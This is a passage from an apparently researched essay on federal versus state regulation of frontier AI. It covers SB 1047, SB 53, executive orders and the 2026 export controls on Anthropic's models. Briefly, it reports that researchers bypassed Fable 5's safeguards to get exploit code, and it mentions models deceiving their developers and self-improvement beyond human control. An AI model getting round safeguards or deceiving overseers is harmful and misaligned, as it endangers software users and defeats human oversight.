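Cooter and Siegel's theory of what Congress may do gives it a strong but not exclusive claim to regulate frontier AI, because a power of Congress does not by itself bar the states from acting. Frazier cited them for the principle that the federal government "alone" is responsible for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability, to support his view that regulating frontier models is exclusively a federal matter. But Siegel calls the states "the default regulators in the American system" and says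 they can handle many problems partly or entirely on their own. He lists pandemics and nuclear proliferation among the problems that states acting individually cannot solve, yet he accepts that states can deal with aspects of them.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Pitfalls of the Collective Action Theory of Constitutional Federalism* (2012) argues that no collective action problem stopped a state from requiring its residents to buy health insurance, if the requirement was as beneficial as its supporters believed. California's passage of SB 53 likewise shows that a state can act alone, though it may still choose too much or too little protection for the country.

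The theory also depends on judgments about whether a problem exists and what would solve it, and the debate over SB 1047 showed that people disagree about both. A 2024 post on the legal blog Balkinization concludes that the question soon becomes who decides, and that courts should defer to Congress.

### States as laboratories

The idea of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice, but Brandeis wrote that a state could try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". He noted that ice was costly to ship and lost weight on the way, so the business was local and Oklahoma's mistakes were unlikely to do much harm in other states.

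An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that states can experiment with rules on how people use AI within their borders, but that rules on a general-purpose technology easily affect people elsewhere. This is a fair objection to quoting Brandeis in defense of SB 1047, especially its ban on releasing dangerous models, because frontier models cross state lines far more easily than the ice at issue in his dissent. But Brandeis would not necessarily have wanted the bill struck down. He was warning judges not to block experiments merely because they thought them unwise, and he wanted both the states and the nation to have the power to experiment.

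States also have weak incentives to experiment, because each can wait and learn from policies that other states have paid to try. *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken 2021) argues that scholars have not explained how states overcome this and other obstacles, such as a lack of money and expertise. Tyler and Gerken give much of the credit to networks of interest groups and other organizations that work across state lines. Frontier AI legislation partly fits this account, since three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047 and other legislatures later copied much of SB 53.

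Rubenstein values state AI laws partly because legislators can compare several policies running at once. That comparison is harder when states copy one another and pass nearly the same law. He also credits SB 1047 with forcing companies to say which rules they would actually accept, and the country learned this even though the bill never took effect.

States can learn less from experimenting with laws to prevent rare catastrophes than with laws that affect something like the price of ice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that frontier AI would cause a catastrophe about once in 100 years without a safety law, and that a law would halve the risk. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it, so ten such years would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. Without the law, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing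 at least one catastrophe. Comparing states would not help much either, since they mostly get the same models.

A state can learn more quickly about the steps meant to prevent a catastrophe. It can find out what an audit costs, whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and how often a model deceives its developer's staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommended policies that generate evidence, including about models that developers use only internally. SB 53's incident reports could provide some of this evidence, but a rise in reports may mean either that models have become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest.

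Frazier suggests that states add expiry dates and frequent independent evaluations to their AI laws. For frontier safety, an evaluation would have to rely on intermediate signs, such as developers' conduct. Illinois will offer an early test when its audits begin in 2028. Because the same few developers serve every state, comparing their conduct before and after the audits start will be more useful than comparing states. Evaluators will also have to separate the effect of the audits from that of other changes in AI over the same years.

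## Whether inaction by Congress justifies state action

The economic case for federal regulation of frontier AI depends on Congress passing a law. Congress had not passed one by August 2024, and Wiener argued that California should therefore act.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener put the case to Lofgren on 11 August, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, and repeated it ten days later in a reply to OpenAI. It has four premises:

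1. Frontier models pose a serious and growing risk to public safety.
2. Congress would be the best body to deal with it.
3. Congress has not done so and probably will not.
4. California can reduce the risk in the meantime.

To support the first premise, Wiener cited security experts who thought AI models were close to being dangerously useful for building biological weapons. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named such weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

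Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, as agreeing that "ideally Congress would handle this". OpenAI's case for federal rules was therefore not enough to answer him. The company also had to show that Congress would act soon, or that a state law would do more harm than good until it did.

Wiener could support a state law even if he expected Congress to replace it eventually, as long as it lasted long enough for its benefits to exceed its setup costs. To use invented figures, suppose a law costs companies $30 million to set up and then produces net benefits of $20 million a year. It would break even after 18 months, so it would lose $10 million if Congress replaced it after one year and gain $30 million if Congress took three. More than two years have now passed without a federal law on frontier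 safety.

If Congress is not going to act, California has one less reason to wait, but that does not make SB 1047 a good bill.

### The claim about floppy disks

Wiener was wrong when he told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry.

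A few days later he made a narrower claim, quoted in GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, that Congress had passed no major technology *regulation* in that time. This is much closer to the truth, because Congress passed its main internet laws, on telecommunications, copyright and children's privacy, between 1996 and 1998, when floppy disks were still common. It regulated spam email in 2003 and made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking in 2018, though whether those two laws count as major is a matter of opinion. Wiener's examples were accurate, as Congress had passed no general law on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality.

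Wiener overstated the comparison with privacy when he told OpenAI that if California had waited for Congress, Californians would have "no protection whatsoever for their data". Federal laws already protected medical records and young children's data online. But he was right that Congress had passed no general privacy law, and that was still true when he repeated the complaint in a February 2026 speech, which Route Fifty reported in *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption*.

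### What the members of Congress objected to

Wiener responded to Lofgren's letter of 7 August by writing about inaction in Congress, but her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, had not argued that frontier AI was a federal matter. She wrote that nobody had yet developed the standards and tests the bill relied on. She also thought the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that its liability rules would stop companies from releasing open-source models. A federal agency had advised the month before against restricting models with public weights for the time being. Lofgren asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

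On 15 August, Lofgren, Eshoo and six other California Democrats wrote to Newsom. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, GovTech reports, and said SB 1047 would endanger the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit".

Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly, and this time they said the state should defer to Congress. They argued that only the federal government could negotiate international rules on AI, and that the bill could damage the country's lead over China. To prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They also argued that a developer in another state could publish a dangerous model online, where Californians could download it.

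This last argument is against Wiener's fourth premise. It is a good argument about models that anyone can download, but a weaker one about models that companies run on their own computers, particularly since most leading American developers are in California. Lofgren and Eshoo also praised the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting, and SB 53 later included versions of both.

If Congress had taken up the text of SB 1047 itself, Lofgren's objections about immature science, speculative harms and open-source models would have applied just as much. The request to defer to Congress and the fear that companies would move to another state would have disappeared. Most of what she and her colleagues wrote was therefore an argument against the bill regardless of which legislature passed it.

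Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, gives even less support to leaving the subject to Congress. She called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), but she wanted California to pass a law that could be a model for the country. She said in a radio interview that the state had "the responsibility to do the right thing", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. OpenAI cited her in its letter asking for federal rules, but her statements support only its criticism of the bill.

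Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to Pelosi and the eight members in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi found it surprising that legislators "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to stop a state from acting. That is a fair answer to the request for deference, but it doesn't address the complaint that the science was immature.

### Whether Congress was already moving

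Business groups disputed Wiener's third premise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would "duplicate the federal efforts". A coalition led by the state chamber answered Wiener more directly, arguing in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) that AI was different from privacy and social media because this time the federal government was already "taking action". Lofgren said on the day of the veto that Congress and the administration were "both moving", according to the House Science Committee Democrats.

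Congress was working on AI. Lofgren and Eshoo counted fifteen House Science Committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, and on 11 September the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the nine bills.

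| Bill | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Put AISI on a statutory footing and have it develop voluntary standards |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Create a federal center to study the robustness and safety of AI |
| AI Development Practices Act | Have NIST catalog good practices and issue voluntary guidance |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers access to computing power and data through a national AI resource |
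| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Develop best practices for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
| Five other House bills | Support small businesses, AI education, workforce training and research at more universities |

None of these bills became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so they all expired. The CREATE AI Act's sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

Enacting everything in the table would not have duplicated SB 1047, because a developer could still have released a frontier model without testing it. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the September meeting by assuring members that the nine bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". The Senate Commerce Committee had approved a bill with some binding duties, but it concerned high-impact uses of AI, such as in critical infrastructure, and it expired as well.

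A more persuasive version of the reply is that Congress was acting in the right order. If the tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, it made sense to pay federal scientists to improve them before requiring anyone to use them. Several of the bills would have helped with that. But Congress did not complete even this step, and because no statute had established AISI, the Trump administration could replace it without asking Congress. Wiener had warned Lofgren that a legislature that waits for standards to become completely clear will never pass anything.

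The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies did not consistently argue that only the federal government should act. In the same letter, they offered to support a California executive order or bill the following year that built on AISI's standards, and pointed out that the coming presidential election would not stop the state from acting in 2025. So they were partly asking for a one-year delay, which is roughly what the veto produced.

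### What Congress has enacted since

The main federal laws on AI since the veto are:

- the annual defense acts of December 2024 and December 2025, which include rules on military AI, and the second of which limits some American investment in Chinese AI companies;
- the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request;
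- the tax and spending act of July 2025, which includes money for AI in defense and energy research.

None of them requires a frontier developer to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. The Take It Down Act does regulate a harm from AI, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Congress can therefore act on AI when its members agree, but they did not agree on frontier safety. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive that September. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

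Wiener's prediction was therefore right for at least the two years after he made it.

### Four kinds of inaction

When Congress passes no law on a subject, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Its members have not had time.
- They want a law but cannot agree on one.
- They have decided that nobody should regulate the subject.
- They have decided to leave it to the states.

If Congress hasn't acted because it lacks time or agreement, a state has no reason to hold back unless a federal law is likely soon. A decision by Congress that nobody should regulate would count against state action, because a state law would defeat its purpose. A decision to leave the subject to the states would count in favor, and Congress made one explicitly for insurance in 1945, in a law that says Congress's silence should not be treated as a barrier to state regulation.

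In the case of AI, some evidence supports each of the first three explanations. Time on the Senate floor is scarce, and the leaders control it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Some politicians preferred no regulation. Lucas presented the absence of regulation as a virtue of the nine bills, and Roll Call reported in September 2026 that President Trump still opposed regulation. But neither a committee chairman nor a president can decide against regulation on behalf of Congress.

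Congress came closest to deciding that nobody should regulate AI when the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously in 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were looking for another way to block enforcement of state AI laws that November. They would not have needed a new law if Congress's silence had already barred states from regulating AI.

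The whole period is best described as one in which Congress could not agree. The Senate's vote does not show that it decided to leave AI to the states, because a senator could vote against a bare ban on state laws and still want Congress to replace them with federal ones. Wiener's argument therefore stands, and he reasonably complained in his 2026 speech that it was "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to do anything.

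### Why courts seldom treat silence as a ban

A federal law needs a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If Congress could displace state law by staying silent, it could overrule the states without meeting these requirements.

In 1988, the Supreme Court considered whether inaction by Congress can block state regulation. Federal price controls on petroleum products had expired in 1981, and Puerto Rico later regulated gasoline prices itself. Oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market by letting its controls lapse. The Court disagreed, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that there is "no federal pre-emption *in vacuo*, without a constitutional text or a federal statute." Frontier AI is an easier case for the states because Congress never imposed controls on it.

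Courts are just as wary of drawing conclusions from failed bills. In 1990 the Supreme Court observed that "several equally tenable inferences" can follow from congressional inaction. A member may vote against a bill because it goes too far or does too little, or because existing law already covers the problem.

A federal agency that has power over a subject can sometimes displace state law by deliberately leaving companies a choice, as regulators did with airbags. But the Supreme Court reads such decisions narrowly. In 2002 it held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats did not stop a man from suing an engine maker under state law after a propeller killed his wife. In 2024 no federal agency had comparable power over the safety of frontier models.

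The other qualification is the dormant Commerce Clause, which restricts the states even when Congress has not acted. In 1876 the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri license requirement for peddlers of out-of-state goods, treating inaction by Congress as "equivalent to a declaration that inter-State commerce shall be free and untrammelled". A broad reading of that statement would have threatened almost any state law on a national business. The modern tests are much narrower, and an even-handed safety law does not fail them merely because Congress has not legislated.

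### Whether state laws speed up or delay federal ones

An opponent could still object that California makes a federal law less likely by acting first. A state that already has a law may fight to keep it, but companies that face several state laws may ask Congress for a single federal one.

California's privacy act gave businesses a reason to want a national law, but Californians defending the act helped to stall a House bill in 2022. Another attempt failed in June 2024, when a House committee canceled its vote. State action may have made agreement harder, though Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law in the decades before California had one.

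By contrast, Congress did act on food labeling after Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food on 1 July 2016. By the end of that month, a national standard had replaced Vermont's rule. The food industry strongly supported the federal law, and almost no other states had their own labeling rules to protect.

The states seem to have influenced what Congress is considering on frontier AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the draft within weeks of the Illinois legislature's vote for a frontier safety bill and a White House order on AI security. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*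 (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the sponsors spent seven weeks revising the proposal and narrowed the part that would displace state law. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, called it a national, risk-based framework. The act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

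These duties closely match those in the three state laws, including the audits in Illinois, while the nine House bills of 2024 contained no similar duties. The resemblance suggests that the states gave Congress a text to work from, and perhaps a reason to start. It does not prove that the states caused the change, because AI also advanced greatly in those two years and alarmed many members of Congress.

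So far the states have affected federal proposals but not federal law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will expire, as the 2024 bills did, if Congress does not pass it by early January.

The November 2026 elections improved the odds that the next Congress, which Democrats will control, will act on AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly. In a letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked the next majority leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day. He wanted the plan to support outside evaluation of models, and suggested considering a ban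 on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control.

Hickenlooper thought his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. A federal law therefore still needs Republican support, but it looks more likely than it did when Wiener wrote to Lofgren. A state considering its first frontier safety law in 2027 has more reason to wait than California had in 2024, but California has no comparable reason to repeal SB 53 before Congress passes a replacement.

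## Federal oversight by executive order

Opponents of SB 1047 could say in 2024 that federal oversight of frontier AI already existed, even though Congress had passed no law on it. They could point to the promises President Biden's administration had obtained from the leading companies, its executive order and its AI Safety Institute (AISI). An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create new legal powers, so it binds a company only if it directs an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted.

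### What existed in 2024

In July 2023, before the executive order, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test major new models before release (partly with outside experts), protect unreleased model weights, and share information about risks. A company that broke its promises might have faced a complaint for deceiving consumers, but no law required it to make them.

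Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing very large models or showed an intent to. A company had to report:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them;
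- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done to improve safety.

Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

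Biden used the Defense Production Act to require the reports from American developers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described the act as a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. The act lets the government demand information from industry for that purpose, but it does not let the government set a general standard of care for software companies, which helps explain why the order required only reports from developers. In September 2024, the same week SB 1047 reached Newsom, the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule.

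The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and for managing the risks of large models. It also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Commerce Department set up AISI inside NIST soon after the order, and the institute published a first draft of its guidance on misuse in July 2024. AISI had no power to make companies follow the guidance. On 29 August, the day SB 1047 passed its final vote in the California Senate, AISI announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to new models before release.

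### The order and the bill compared

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million; also some large-scale fine-tuning |
| Computing clusters covered | 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 operations per second |
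| Developers' main duties | Report on training, security and red-team results | Take precautions before training, withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk, hire auditors, report incidents |
| Cluster operators' main duties | Report the cluster's location and power | Identify customers who buy enough capacity to train a covered model |
| Enforcement | Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act | Attorney general, in court |
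| Maximum penalty | None in the order; the act allows a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for willfully withholding information | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
| How it could end | A president's signature | A repeal, a court ruling or a federal statute |

The thresholds match because the bill's drafters borrowed them from the order. They also copied the order's language on computing clusters almost word for word, omitting only the condition that the machines be in a single data center. The bill has no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biological models. That threshold covered specialized models trained with a thousandth of the computing power set by the general threshold, which partly addressed the objection Newsom later raised about small models.

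The order required developers to report their activities to the government but did not impose the duty of care in SB 1047. If a company's testers found that a new model gave a novice real help in making a pathogen, the order required the company to send the result to the Commerce Department and describe any safeguards it had added. The company could then release the model, and the department had no power under the order to stop it. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release while an unreasonable risk remained, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce that.

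The order did not clearly require companies to run red-team tests. Until NIST published its guidance, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests would have had no results to report.

The California Legislature told developers to consider guidance from AISI and NIST. It also listed four factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the model's risks. Federal guidance was not on the list, but a developer that ignored a test published by AISI would have had trouble showing that its investigation was rigorous. California would therefore have given companies a legal reason to use any tests that federal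 scientists wrote.

### Whether the order made the bill unnecessary

ITIF argued in February 2024 that Wiener was wrong to call federal action unlikely, because the Commerce Department was already doing "commendable work" under the order. It did not want California to "duplicate and convolute this process". In an August letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said it had "signed on to" the order, which it said included voluntary commitments and provided "a valuable framework to standardize and formalize safety efforts".

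OpenAI's description is wrong. Companies do not sign executive orders, and they had made their commitments three months before this one, as OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in the same letter. The mistake makes the federal arrangements look more demanding than they were. The order required reports, but the companies' promises to act carefully were voluntary and not part of it.

ITIF was right about some duplication, because a developer would have described its security measures and test results to both the federal government and California, in different documents. ITIF was writing about the first version of the bill, which competed with NIST's work more than the final version did.

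But the order could have made the bill unnecessary only if it had covered the same developers, protected the public about as well, and lasted. It covered nearly the same developers but gave much less protection, because it let companies decide whether to release a dangerous model. There was also no good reason in August 2024 to expect it to last. The Republican platform, adopted in July, promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", and the presidential election was less than three months away when OpenAI wrote its letter. OpenAI did see that AISI was vulnerable, since its letter endorsed a Senate bill that would have given the institute "Congressional backing", but that bill expired with the others.

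ITIF's reply also did not address Wiener's argument, which rested on inaction by Congress. An agency's work under an executive order does not show that Congress will legislate.

### The revocation and the end of AISI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the revocation was in section 2(ggg) of a new order that canceled 78 presidential actions. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, and its duties would have continued after the revocation.

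AISI continued to operate after the revocation, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that governments had used national security as a pretext for regulation. The new center kept the voluntary tests and put more weight on national security risks and foreign models. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024, and many other leading labs followed in May 2026.

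The promise to cooperate outlasted the legal duty to report, perhaps because it suited both sides. Companies get help from experts with access to classified information, and the government sees new models early. But a company can stop cooperating when the arrangement no longer suits it.

### Early access for the government

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had signed an order against state AI laws the previous December, and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the two orders as connected.

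The June order works in these steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
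4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get early access to strengthen their defenses.

Another clause says nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for releasing AI models. Just Security, a legal site, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new statute, and the order invoked none for this purpose.

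This design is better than either of the 2023–24 measures in one way, because it selects models by what they can do instead of by how much computing power went into them. It is also much narrower, because its test covers only cyberattacks. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

The order also moved the central technical judgment from NIST to the NSA, which, unlike NIST, does not publish its guidance. Developers and state officials may therefore not be allowed to read the standard, which would make it difficult for states to build on it.

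### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to turn off both models for all customers because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

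Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the method could make a cyber weapon work (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was, saying that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could write the same code.

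Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable returned the next day.

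The department's legal authority was doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China but never one this broad. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the authority plausible, but he was writing on 15 June, before the letter was public.

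Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written with access to the letter's text, was more skeptical. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem is that giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country only if it reveals the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code.

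The government could reply that foreign labs can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. That is a serious concern, but export rules have not usually treated the possibility of such laborious copying as a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein took as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. A legal technology company sued over the letter on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may make the case moot.

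### From voluntary access to something like a license

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead released the model to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and in July it received approval for a broad launch. Adam Conner describes these steps in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that together they amount to a license in practice, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will not feel free to refuse a request.

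The export controls did not legally contradict the June order, because the order's clause on licensing limits only one of its sections and the department relied on a separate statute. Conner's charge of a "stark contradiction" is stronger as a practical point. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", and set no criteria for doing so. Those commitments included early government access to new models and a share of computing power for government research. Anthropic now risks losing its newest product if it breaks them, whereas a company that broke a promise to the White House in 2023 risked mainly its reputation. Still, two episodes in one month are thin evidence of a settled system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree.

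Nobody outside the government and its partners can check the rules in the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. As of mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in Lawfare, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether a company that took part could also share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

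Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including any that identified the legal authority for the framework. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

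There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since publishing a list of hacking problems would help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. These reasons apply less clearly to the program's legal authority or its rules on who may take part.

### What a president can do that a state cannot

The federal executive can act quickly. The Commerce Department removed a product from worldwide use within hours, without a hearing, whereas SB 1047 would have required California's attorney general to persuade a judge. Federal agencies can also run classified tests and restrict exports, which no state can do. They can deal with a developer anywhere in the country, whether or not it does business in California, a power that Wiener's opponents doubted California had.

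But executive power has gaps that a state law would not. The letter of 12 June barred only foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not verify nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using a model that the government considered dangerous. Export law is poorly suited to protecting people in California from someone in Nevada. SB 1047 would have restricted the release itself, whoever the users were.

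Executive policy is also easy to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office, and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A later president could revoke the June order just as quickly, and the current administration could rewrite its framework without telling the public. The statutes behind these policies are more durable. Any president can still use the export control law, within whatever limits the courts set, so companies have a continuing reason to fear intervention without a stable rule for how to avoid it.

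California would have to pass another statute to repeal SB 53, and until then a developer can read what the state requires and challenge a penalty in court. When Anthropic regained access to its models, it called for similar federal rules, which Congress or regulators would write into law and apply equally to all frontier developers. Rozenshtein and Conner both want Congress to set standards and a process for blocking a model. As of December 2026, Congress has not done so, and New York's and Illinois's laws have yet to take effect, so SB 53 is the only American law in force written specifically for the safety of frontier models.

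## Frontier AI as a matter of national security

Unlike the federal government, states cannot restrict exports and have no intelligence agencies. OpenAI relied on this difference in its 21 August 2024 letter to Wiener, which opposed SB 1047 mainly because frontier AI affects national security and the country's competition with China.

### What OpenAI argued

Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. OpenAI made four arguments about security:

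1. Federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
2. States would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists.
3. Rules on frontier AI affect export controls, investment rules and diplomacy, which are federal responsibilities.
4. One federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China.

OpenAI did leave some work to the states, suggesting that they pass laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and that they help build data centers and power plants. This divides AI policy by subject, which is a poor guide to whether the states or the federal government can do the work. For example, protecting an employee from dismissal is ordinary employment law, even if she reported that a model could help make nerve gas.

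The company also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government primarily regulates. The telephone is a bad example because the federal Communications Act of 1934 left local service to the states, and state commissions set local telephone rates for decades.

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, preserved on Longterm Wiki as *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He said OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". This was nearly accurate, because OpenAI did not call the required tests or protocols unreasonable, though it did object to giving a state attorney general and a state board responsibility for weapons risks.

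### Which tasks need federal powers

OpenAI's point about expertise is strongest for nuclear weapons. Federal law treats weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, so a tester may need a security clearance to judge whether a model's answer is correct. California has a nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, but it belongs to the federal Energy Department.

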